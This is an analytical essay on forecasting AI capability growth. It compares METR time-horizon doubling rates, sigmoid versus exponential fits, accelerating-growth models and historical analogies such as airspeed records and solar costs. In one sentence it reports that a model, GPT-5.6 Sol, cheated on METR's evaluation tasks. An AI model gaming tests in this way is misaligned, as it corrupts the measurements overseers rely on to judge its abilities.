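Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies in the original collection because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the selection used each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved quickly for six years and then stalled for fifteen might fail the test and be left out of the sample, even though its early years would have tempted people to project a trend. The published errors are therefore probably somewhat too small for someone who can't yet know whether a technology will keep improving. Even among the 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, although few of the histories were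 long enough to test this.

The data are also costs, or in a few cases prices. A dollar per watt means the same thing at $100 as at $1, at least after adjusting for inflation. Measures of capability often lack this consistency. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The historical data on products such as milk and transistors provide no way to correct for such differences in difficulty between equal steps on a chart.

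### Three start dates

Forecasters of AI have a short record of a very fast trend, and they have to decide where it begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the length of task that the best AI systems complete half the time. Each uses data up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new test:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Projected horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
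|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times | 70 hours, under two working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | 256 hours, about six working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 times | 1,600 hours, about 40 working weeks |

Someone planning for AI that can do two weeks of a programmer's work would prepare very differently from someone planning for AI that can do most of a year's work, yet the same organisation published all three rates in one table. The rates are also not independent evidence, because both longer windows include the data since 2024.

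On the new test, METR gives a confidence interval only for the doubling time since 2023, from 107 to 161 days. Over two years, that range implies growth of between 23 and 113 times. The projection also depends on the test. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which implies growth of about 100 times over two years. Moving to the new tasks, with a slightly different set of models, tripled that projection. The revision lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, because METR reused the old scores of the three oldest models instead of retesting them, and because a difference of the same few doublings has little effect on a trend over seven years.

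In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, examined another source of error, the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the method, but even a 10% error matters over two years. Two years of growth would multiply the time horizon by about 570 if the doubling time were 10% shorter than 88.6 days, and by about 180 if it were 10% longer. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out.

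The projections differ less on when AI will reach a given horizon. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about five doublings from 320 minutes. At the three rates, AI would reach it in February 2027, September 2027 or July 2028. When a trend is exponential and fast, a large error in the level corresponds to a modest error in the date. Solar modules improve slowly, so for them a factor of 3.2 corresponds to more than eleven years of progress. A forecaster can therefore give a fairly useful estimate of the year in which AI will reach a given horizon, even if their estimate of its horizon in a given year is almost useless.

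### What the error formula implies for AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much error to expect even if the rate of improvement stays the same. METR's record from 2019 to late 2025 contains about seven yearly changes, and its doubling time of 196.5 days is a rise of 1.29 a year in the natural logarithm. If Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise held for AI, K, their measure of noise, would be about 1. The true figure is probably lower, because this extrapolates well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their data, and METR describes its long trend as smooth. With a K of 0.5, a two-year projection from seven changes is typically off by a factor of 2.7, or about nine months of progress. With a K of 1, it is typically off by a factor of 7, or about 18 months.

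The formula can't be used for the window that starts in 2024, because the expected squared error is finite only if m is greater than three, and that window held only about two yearly changes in January 2026. Shorter time steps would give a better estimate of K, but the slope would still depend on two years of progress. If K is 0.5, shocks alone leave the yearly rate uncertain by 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Over the next two years, that uncertainty grows to 0.7 in the logarithm, or a factor of two, not counting new shocks.

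### When a short window is better

One argument for using only recent data is that older data may describe a process that no longer exists. In late 2024 AI developers began releasing reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, including METR's horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models gave the best predictions, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. If this change is real, a single line through all the data averages the two rates and underestimates the current one.

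The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of results on that test from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. Still, someone forecasting progress in work that is hard to check has less reason to prefer the fast recent rate.

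*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by someone who now works at METR, describes forecasts for 2026 that relied on the long trend. The rate of improvement from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month of making the forecasts, the author thought those for software engineering were much too conservative.

The case for the long window is that a short one may mistake noise for a change. The random walk shows where the balance lies. Suppose the rate may have changed b years ago, after a years at the old rate. Adding the old years reduces the noise in the estimated slope but pulls it towards the old rate. The recent data give the better estimate of the current rate if the true change in the yearly rate is larger than

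K × √(1/a + 1/b).

This is also the standard error of the forecaster's estimate of the change. So dropping the old data helps only when the change is large enough to distinguish from noise.

With five years before the change and two after, the threshold is 0.84 × K. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay arguing for the faster trend, puts growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. In natural logarithms, those rates are 2.3 and 1.1, a difference of 1.2. If K is 0.5, the difference is nearly three standard errors and the recent window looks better. If K is 1, the difference is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance, particularly if someone chose the start date after looking at the chart.

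The scale may also account for part of the apparent change. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's new tasks, about six doublings below Opus 4.5. Some two and a half of those doublings fall below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder, so the window since 2024 begins with some easy doublings. This concern applies less to the later doublings, from half an hour to five hours, which were harder to achieve but still came quickly.

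Even a real change in the rate of improvement may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a large share of spending on computing. Developers could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but they can't once it is most of the budget. A forecaster who projects the recent rate forward because of a particular cause should ask how long that cause can last.

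A compromise is to use all the data but give older points less weight. Farmer and Lafond mention this option for technologies whose improvement rates drift. This weighting avoids a sudden cut-off, but the forecaster still has to decide how fast the weights should fall and should first test that choice on past data.

### Testing for a break without picking it afterwards

Trying every possible start date can make a steady trend look as if it has changed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with their own method. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, fits two straight lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit, and detects an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On artificial data in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average,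 and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

So even if the method never missed a real doubling of the pace, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study and combining it with other evidence.

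A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing the date for reasons outside the data. The release of the first reasoning model is a good candidate because a change could be expected then. The date is not fully independent of the scores, since people might have paid less attention to reasoning models if they had performed badly. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to data up to the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. They deliberately chose the date least favourable to the old trend, but its projection only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

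If there is no obvious date for a break in the trend, the forecaster can search for one, provided that the error bars account for the search. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, does this for a measure it calls the compute multiplier. At every release date with at least three models on each side, it tests how much better two lines fit than one, and it places the break where the improvement is greatest. This puts the break in December 2025, with a doubling time of 14.0 months before it and 3.0 months after. To estimate the uncertainty, the study repeats the whole analysis, including the search, on many resampled versions of the data, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later doubling time. Treating December 2025 as known in advance gives a narrower interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months, which overstates the precision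 of the estimate.

Predicting later data is a stricter test of a curve than fitting past data. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, so it couldn't choose a time span that favoured a particular answer. It also dropped individual data points to see whether that changed which curve did best. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the one that splits at reasoning models, so Epoch AI concludes that progress has sped up but does not give a precise rate.

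An estimate of how much progress has sped up depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison as well as the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores may be measured against an unusually slow period. If a normal pace were 20% faster than the one METR used, the speed-up would fall to about 1.6-fold. The estimate also depends on which models are included, since it was about 1.7-fold before METR added models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

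The most convincing test is to write down the projections from both windows and compare them with later results. The ratio between projections at METR's fastest and slowest rates doubles about every 161 days. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out some ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the long trend implied a horizon of about 7 hours and the recent one about 9. Both fall within METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't show which trend is more accurate.

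METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The two projections take about 11 months to differ by a factor of four, the full width of that range. Starting from Opus 4.5, the long trend would reach about 17 hours by October 2026, and the recent trend about 67. Both are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so a forecaster would need a harder test to tell which projection was right.

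## Can the data show whether progress will speed up, continue or level off?

All of METR's projected rates assume the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace. Growth could instead slow as the time horizon nears a ceiling, or each doubling could come sooner than the last. After ten years these three paths would produce very different time horizons, but for the first few years they can be too close together for any measurement to tell apart.

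### How a ceiling hides

The usual formula for a sigmoid is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling and k sets the early growth rate. The turning point, t₀, is when y reaches half the ceiling and its gains per month begin to shrink. Long before then, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so y is very close to

E(t) = L × e^(k(t − t₀)),

which is a pure exponential. Early data can show how fast E grows and how high it is, but not L and t₀ separately. If we double the ceiling and move the turning point later by one doubling time, E doesn't change at all.

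The gap between the two curves follows from the formulas:

y = E × (1 − y/L).

A sigmoid therefore falls below its exponential by exactly the fraction of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. The three curves in the table all double every six months at first, and the pure exponential is at five hours today.

| Date | Ceiling of 50 hours | Ceiling of 500 hours | No ceiling |
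|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 18.6 minutes | 18.7 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| One year ago | 73 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Today | 4.5 hours | 5.0 hours | 5 hours |
| In two years | 31 hours | 69 hours | 80 hours |
| In four years | 48 hours | 360 hours | 1,280 hours |

METR's estimate of one model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and a sigmoid doesn't fall that far below the exponential it first follows until its turning point. Results from many models could reveal the ceiling somewhat earlier, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate k from the same results, and a slightly lower estimate of k can hide a 10% gap between the two curves.

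### Spain in March 2020

Epidemics are a good test of whether turning points can be predicted, because scientists know why epidemics end. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain using a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. It added a lockdown to the model, which susceptible people enter at a rate q and leave at a rate p.

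If each case infects R₀ others before the lockdown, the number once it has taken full effect is

R₀ × p/(p + q).

When each infected person starts infecting fewer others, the epidemic shrinks only if the average falls below 1. Otherwise it keeps growing exponentially, at a slower rate, until it runs out of people to infect. The curve of cases bends downwards either way, so a bend doesn't show that a peak is near.

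Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March. It matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was a bad estimate.

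They then checked whether better data would have helped. They generated artificial case counts from the model's own equations, with no noise or gaps, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The lockdown in this artificial epidemic was too weak to stop it, but the fit still produced a wide range of possible futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. Any practical fit has to allow for some error, and many combinations of p, q and the other rates matched the early counts almost equally well. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

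Castro and colleagues also warn against simple growth curves such as the logistic sigmoid, which have a built-in ceiling. These curves can't describe an epidemic that slows down without stopping, so anyone who fits one has already assumed that growth will end. Fitting a sigmoid to AI progress makes the same assumption, and there is no agreed set of equations to use instead.

### Four curves through one set of results

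Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability together. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The second and third, a quadratic and a power law, can bend upwards, and the fourth levels off.

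All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for two milestones, a horizon of one month and a horizon of 125 years. Moss connects the second with the fully automated programmer in forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Each cell gives the average date, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
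|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The doubling time in the straight-line version is 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure since 2023. Moss re-estimates each system's level, so the dates may differ from those projected from METR's published horizons. Moss points out that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known.

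Commenting on the essay, Thomas Kwa of METR objected that METR's records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four curves to the full record. Their scores were even closer together, although none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

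Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely differed from the one Moss had assumed at the start, so the data provided almost no information about the date.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was a harder test because it scored their predictions on later models. But none of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison couldn't show whether one that does would have predicted just as well.

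### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls the typical horizon, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length, which Moss calls the marginal horizon.

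A system's success rate on an average one-hour task can be far from its success rate on a random one. For example, say its odds of success on an average one-hour task are 4:1, or 80%. If a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third have odds 16 times better, and a third have odds 16 times worse, its success rates on the three groups are 80%, 98% and 20%, and its chance on a random task is only 66%. The easy tasks raise the overall rate only a little, because 80% is already high, while the hard tasks lower it a lot. If the success rate on an average task is 50%, the two effects cancel and the two rates are equal.

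METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute. Anyone who wants to give the model work without first sorting it by difficulty needs the marginal figure.

Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not typical, but doubted that it was marginal either.

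Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right measure to use, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the disagreement could come from errors in METR's task lengths, many of which are only estimates. A one-hour task mislabelled as ten minutes looks like an unusually hard ten-minute task. Moss's model counts that as real variation in difficulty, which pulls the marginal horizon down. METR's analysis in March also found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

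Barry's explanation is plausible and makes a tenfold overstatement unlikely, but nobody has shown what the correct figure is. Choosing between the typical and marginal definitions moves Moss's date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of growth. For a 125-year horizon at 80% success, switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves the date by almost three years on the typical definition and by more than three and a half years on the marginal one.

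### A turning point on 6 June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their preprint, 9 February 2026. METR had also fitted a sigmoid in its original study, but found a turning point far in the future.

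The early date is partly due to how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised the squared error in raw time, while METR fits its trend to logarithms. If a curve misses GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10%, the squared error is about 188. If it doubles GPT-4's horizon from four minutes to eight, the squared error is only 16. In logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 is about 50 times as large as the one for GPT-5.

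A fit to raw times therefore depends mostly on the last few models, for which METR's estimates are least certain. Castro and colleagues used logarithms for their epidemic data because raw numbers would have given too much weight to later dates. Raw time is a reasonable scale for someone who cares how many hours a forecast is off by, but a poor one for deciding whether seven years of growth have been exponential.

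Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since they scored both curves on a scale that only theirs was designed to fit. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it on the same 15 points they used to fit it, because they had too few models to hold any back.

We can estimate the sigmoid's unstated ceiling, because it is twice the curve's height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and the curve runs close to the recent data points, so the ceiling can hardly be much above four and a half hours.

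Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached four hours and 49 minutes on the old version of METR's test. It came out in the same month as the newest of the 15 models in the fit, but was not included. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours on the new version of the test. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new version than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours, still well short of 12.

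This is strong evidence against the fitted curve, though not quite proof. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, and its estimate using only private tasks was seven hours and 11 minutes. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours even with its cheating counted as failure, though its interval also starts at five hours and the same few long tasks affect both results. Still, if the real ceiling were seven hours, it is unlikely that two models from different companies would both score so far above it.

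The failed fit is much weaker evidence about whether AI progress will level off at some other height. Anyone can add Opus 4.6 to the data and fit a new sigmoid with a higher ceiling and a later turning point. Nearly every result so far is compatible with a ceiling of either 50 or 5,000 hours.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", a stronger claim than their data could support. They were right that the data can't rule out a plateau, but a sigmoid fitted to those data is at least as fragile as an exponential, and they reported a date from theirs without an error range.

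Their second model has a better argument behind it. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning training added since late 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base technology and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is left out for models without reasoning. While one technology levels off, the other can keep the total growing roughly exponentially. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for the base technology and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, the long exponential trend is a series of sigmoids, and it will end if nobody develops the next technology.

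Ge and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the model, with any number of technologies all growing from the start, the total grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology passes its turning point, and finally levels off. The percentage growth rate in this version can only fall, so it can't by itself explain why METR's trend has become steeper since 2024. The fitted model can, because it adds reasoning partway through.

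Opus 4.6's result didn't refute this second model, because the model's last turning point was still to come in February. Results from after June 2026 could test it, but METR's horizon estimates are now too uncertain to show whether growth has slowed.

The paper's title was a question until the version for ICML, a major machine learning conference, which is called *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the turning point has passed and does not mention any later model, but it adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Stating the fitted ceiling would be a good first step, because readers could then see immediately when a new model had passed it.

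### Seven years so far

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the Wharton curve first in a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and years of forecasts that solar installations were about to stop accelerating. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that people can predict a plateau too soon, but not how often predicted plateaus turn out to be real.

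He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did level off. It rose through several generations of engines, each of which reached its limits before another took over. It then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues expect something very similar for AI if breakthroughs stop.

When we know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. Suppose a trend has lasted a years, and that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least r more years only if that fraction is no more than a/(a + r), so

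chance of lasting at least r more years = a/(a + r).

This is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so a is seven. The trend has a 7/9 chance, or about 78%, of lasting two more years, and about a 22% chance of ending sooner.

The median here is seven more years, because the chance of lasting that long is 7/14. The mean is infinite, because the small chances of extremely long lives add to it without limit. Alexander says both that a trend continues "on average" for as long as it already has and that this is the median.

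Under a Pareto distribution whose mean is seven more years, the chance that the trend lasts another r years is (a/(a + r))², where a is its current age of seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life falls to 2.9 years. Both distributions are versions of Lindy's law, but this one gives nearly twice the risk of the trend ending within two years.

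The answer also depends on which trend we mean. If the trend began with reasoning models about two years ago, the first formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance is about 13%. Alexander's rule counts any change in a trend's shape as an end, including an acceleration. So 22% is the chance of either a slowdown or an acceleration, and if we accept the rule, the chance of a slowdown alone must be smaller.

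We probably aren't looking at a random moment, because people began to argue about METR's chart when the trend had already gone on long enough to be striking. We also know quite a lot about what drives AI progress, such as how quickly companies can build data centres. Alexander offers the rule only for people who distrust all such knowledge, and he admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

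The formula is still a useful default, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trend must end soon simply because all exponentials end. But it doesn't justify confident long projections, because it also gives the trend a 42% chance of ending within five years and a 59% chance of ending within ten.

### When each doubling is easier than the last

Forecasts of accelerating growth are just as fragile. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasting model, a parameter d sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the coding time horizon is than the one before. Each doubling takes the same effort as the last if d is 1, less if d is below 1, and more if d is above 1.

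With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays the projected arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster group of settings, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

A simplified version shows why d matters so much. Let the first doubling take T months, and let each later one take d times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

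T × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months, or n × T if d is exactly 1. If d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table uses a T of four months. Sixteen doublings would take a horizon from four hours to about 130 working years.

| d | Five doublings | Sixteen doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 months | 25 months | 27 months |
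| 0.92 | 17 months | 37 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 64 months | never |
| 1.08 | 23 months | 121 months | never |

After five doublings, the curves for d = 0.92 and d = 1 are three months apart. An error of a factor of two in one horizon is equivalent to a shift of about four months, so a forecaster could easily mistake one curve for the other. By the sixteenth doubling, the curves are more than two years apart. The more complicated AI Futures model relates doublings to research effort and lets AI speed up that research, but its results are sensitive to d for the same reason.

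Its designers expect d to be below 1 because long projects may eventually stop requiring new skills. If an AI system could reliably complete projects that take a person ten years, it would be odd if it still needed four more doublings of ability to complete 160-year projects. They argue that at some point the system has all the skills that long projects require, and the horizon must then rise without limit.

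The main objection is that longer tasks also give a system more chances to make an error it can't recover from. Suppose the probability of such an error is ε in each hour of work. The system then completes a task of t hours with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. If ε is 1%, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate falls to zero. If error rates halve at regular intervals, the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

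A system that improves at noticing and fixing its own mistakes could do much better than this, as people do on long projects. So the designers may be right that the horizon will eventually rise sharply. But their argument doesn't establish whether that rise starts at 20 hours or at 20,000, and a forecast for the next five years depends on when it starts.

A sudden rise in the horizon wouldn't necessarily mean that AI was improving faster. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI could change beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks now cover. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder than 30-hour ones, steady improvement would quickly raise the horizon from 30 hours to 100, but if they were much harder, the same improvement would look like a plateau. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours, the scores followed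 the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a straight line on their scale.

### Choosing weights for the curves

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can still give each one a weight and combine their predictions. For example, Moss's three curves without a ceiling each give at least a 97% chance that the 50% horizon will reach one month by the end of 2029, while the curve that levels off gives almost no chance. Someone who gives the levelling-off curve a weight of 10% will therefore forecast close to 90%, and someone who gives it 50% will forecast close to 50%.

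METR's data up to the end of 2025 can't settle this disagreement, because all four curves fit them about equally well. The data should therefore hardly change the weight given to each curve. The choice between steady and accelerating growth also matters for forecasting when the horizon will reach 125 years. The straight line gives less than a 3% chance of this happening by the end of 2030, while the quadratic's average date is a year earlier.

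New results can change how much weight a forecaster gives to a possible ceiling, as Opus 4.6's did for ceilings of a few hours, but they are much weaker evidence about ceilings far above the best current model. A forecaster who gives a 50-hour ceiling a weight of 30% and a 5,000-hour ceiling 5% needs a reason other than the curve, such as an estimate of when developers will run out of money, chips or training data.

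## What can a forecast rest on besides a fitted curve?

In April 1939 the German pilot Fritz Wendel flew a propeller-driven Messerschmitt at 755 kilometres an hour. The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 41. Nobody could tell from the records alone where the rise would stop, but engineers could still predict a good deal about what would happen next because they knew what had been raising speeds and what would limit them.

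### Engines and their limits

A propeller tip circles the hub while moving forward with the aeroplane, so if the forward speed is v and the circling speed is u, the tip moves through the air at √(v² + u²). Near the speed of sound, about 1,225 km/h at ground level, shock waves form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. When the aeroplane flies at 755 km/h, the tips can circle at up to 965 km/h before they reach the speed of sound, but at 1,000 km/h they can circle at only 708 km/h. The power needed to overcome drag also rises with the cube of speed, so flying at 1,000 km/h takes at least 2.3 times as much power as flying at 755 km/h.

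A forecaster in 1939 who concluded that propeller aeroplanes with piston engines were close to their top speed would have been right. Fifty years later, a heavily modified one reached 850 km/h, only 13% faster than Wendel. The same forecast for aeroplanes of every kind had failed by November 1945, when a British jet flew at 976 km/h. The evidence that mattered most in 1939 came from jet engines on test benches, which did not appear in the speed records. Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 and run one in 1937, and a German jet flew four months after Wendel's record.

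Jets have a limit of their own. Air that a fast aeroplane brings to a stop heats up to

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The American SR-71 set the present record of 3,530 km/h in 1976, at an M of about 3.3. The air at that height is at about −56 °C, but the formula gives over 400 °C for air stopped against the aircraft, and about 1,000 °C at an M of 5. Aluminium is too weak at such temperatures, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

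The jet engine already had a possible successor in the rocket, which had powered the X-15 to 7,274 km/h in 1967. That flight didn't qualify for the official record because a bomber had carried the X-15 into the air. Armed forces found that satellites and missiles could do much of what a faster aeroplane would have done, and airlines cared more about saving fuel than about speed. Forecasting from drivers therefore means asking how much further each driver can go, what could replace it, and whether anyone will pay for the replacement.

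When several drivers multiply together, this kind of forecast can give the date and size of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power used to train the best AI systems grows fourfold a year because spending triples and better chips supply the remaining factor of 1.33. If developers now spend $10 billion and investors will fund no more than $300 billion, spending can grow 30-fold, which takes 3.1 years. After that, growth comes only from better chips, and the doubling time lengthens from six months to about 29. If the spending limit is actually $600 billion, the slowdown comes less than eight months later, so even a rough estimate of the limit gives a useful date. The forecaster still has to judge whether better algorithms could take over from spending, as jets took over from propellers.

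### Floors that gave way

Physics and the human eye limit an LED's efficiency, and a better factory can't change that. Many of the limits in forecasts can change much more easily. Gambhir (2021) lists both material shortages and basic ceilings on efficiency and performance as reasons why costs might stop falling, but a shortage can end when someone opens a mine or finds a substitute. Quartz reported that solar prices rose a little in early 2021 because polysilicon had become expensive, but this did not set a permanent minimum price for solar.

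Energy modellers often wrote a minimum cost for solar power into their models, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that models expected solar costs to fall by an average of 2.6% a year, when they actually fell by about 15%. Over ten years, a cost falls by 23% at the first rate and 80% at the second. A forecaster who relies on a limit should be able to say what would have to change for the technology to pass it. The limit deserves a lot of weight if a law of nature would have to change, but if somebody would only have to find a cheaper material, the forecaster needs an estimate of how often people find one.

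### Borrowing a rate from similar technologies

When a technology is too young to have a cost trend, a forecaster can use the trends of similar older technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, instead of guessing future costs, which they do badly. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. Solar panels are simple and identical, while nuclear plants are complex and often built to order, which helps explain why solar power became far cheaper and nuclear power didn't.

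Sievert and colleagues, who developed the method in 2024, checked it against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The projected ranges overlapped the real costs by 83% to 100%. The result is encouraging, but the test covered three technologies whose histories were already known. Base rates of this kind are also little help with a technology that resembles several others in different ways. An AI model, for example, looks like an extreme case of a mass-produced good because copying it costs almost nothing, but fitting it into a hospital's records and routines may be more like building a power station.

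### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

An ability that doesn't exist yet may have no rising score to project. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating trends works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree but badly for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, cites a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng showing what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, all of which had become central by 2025.

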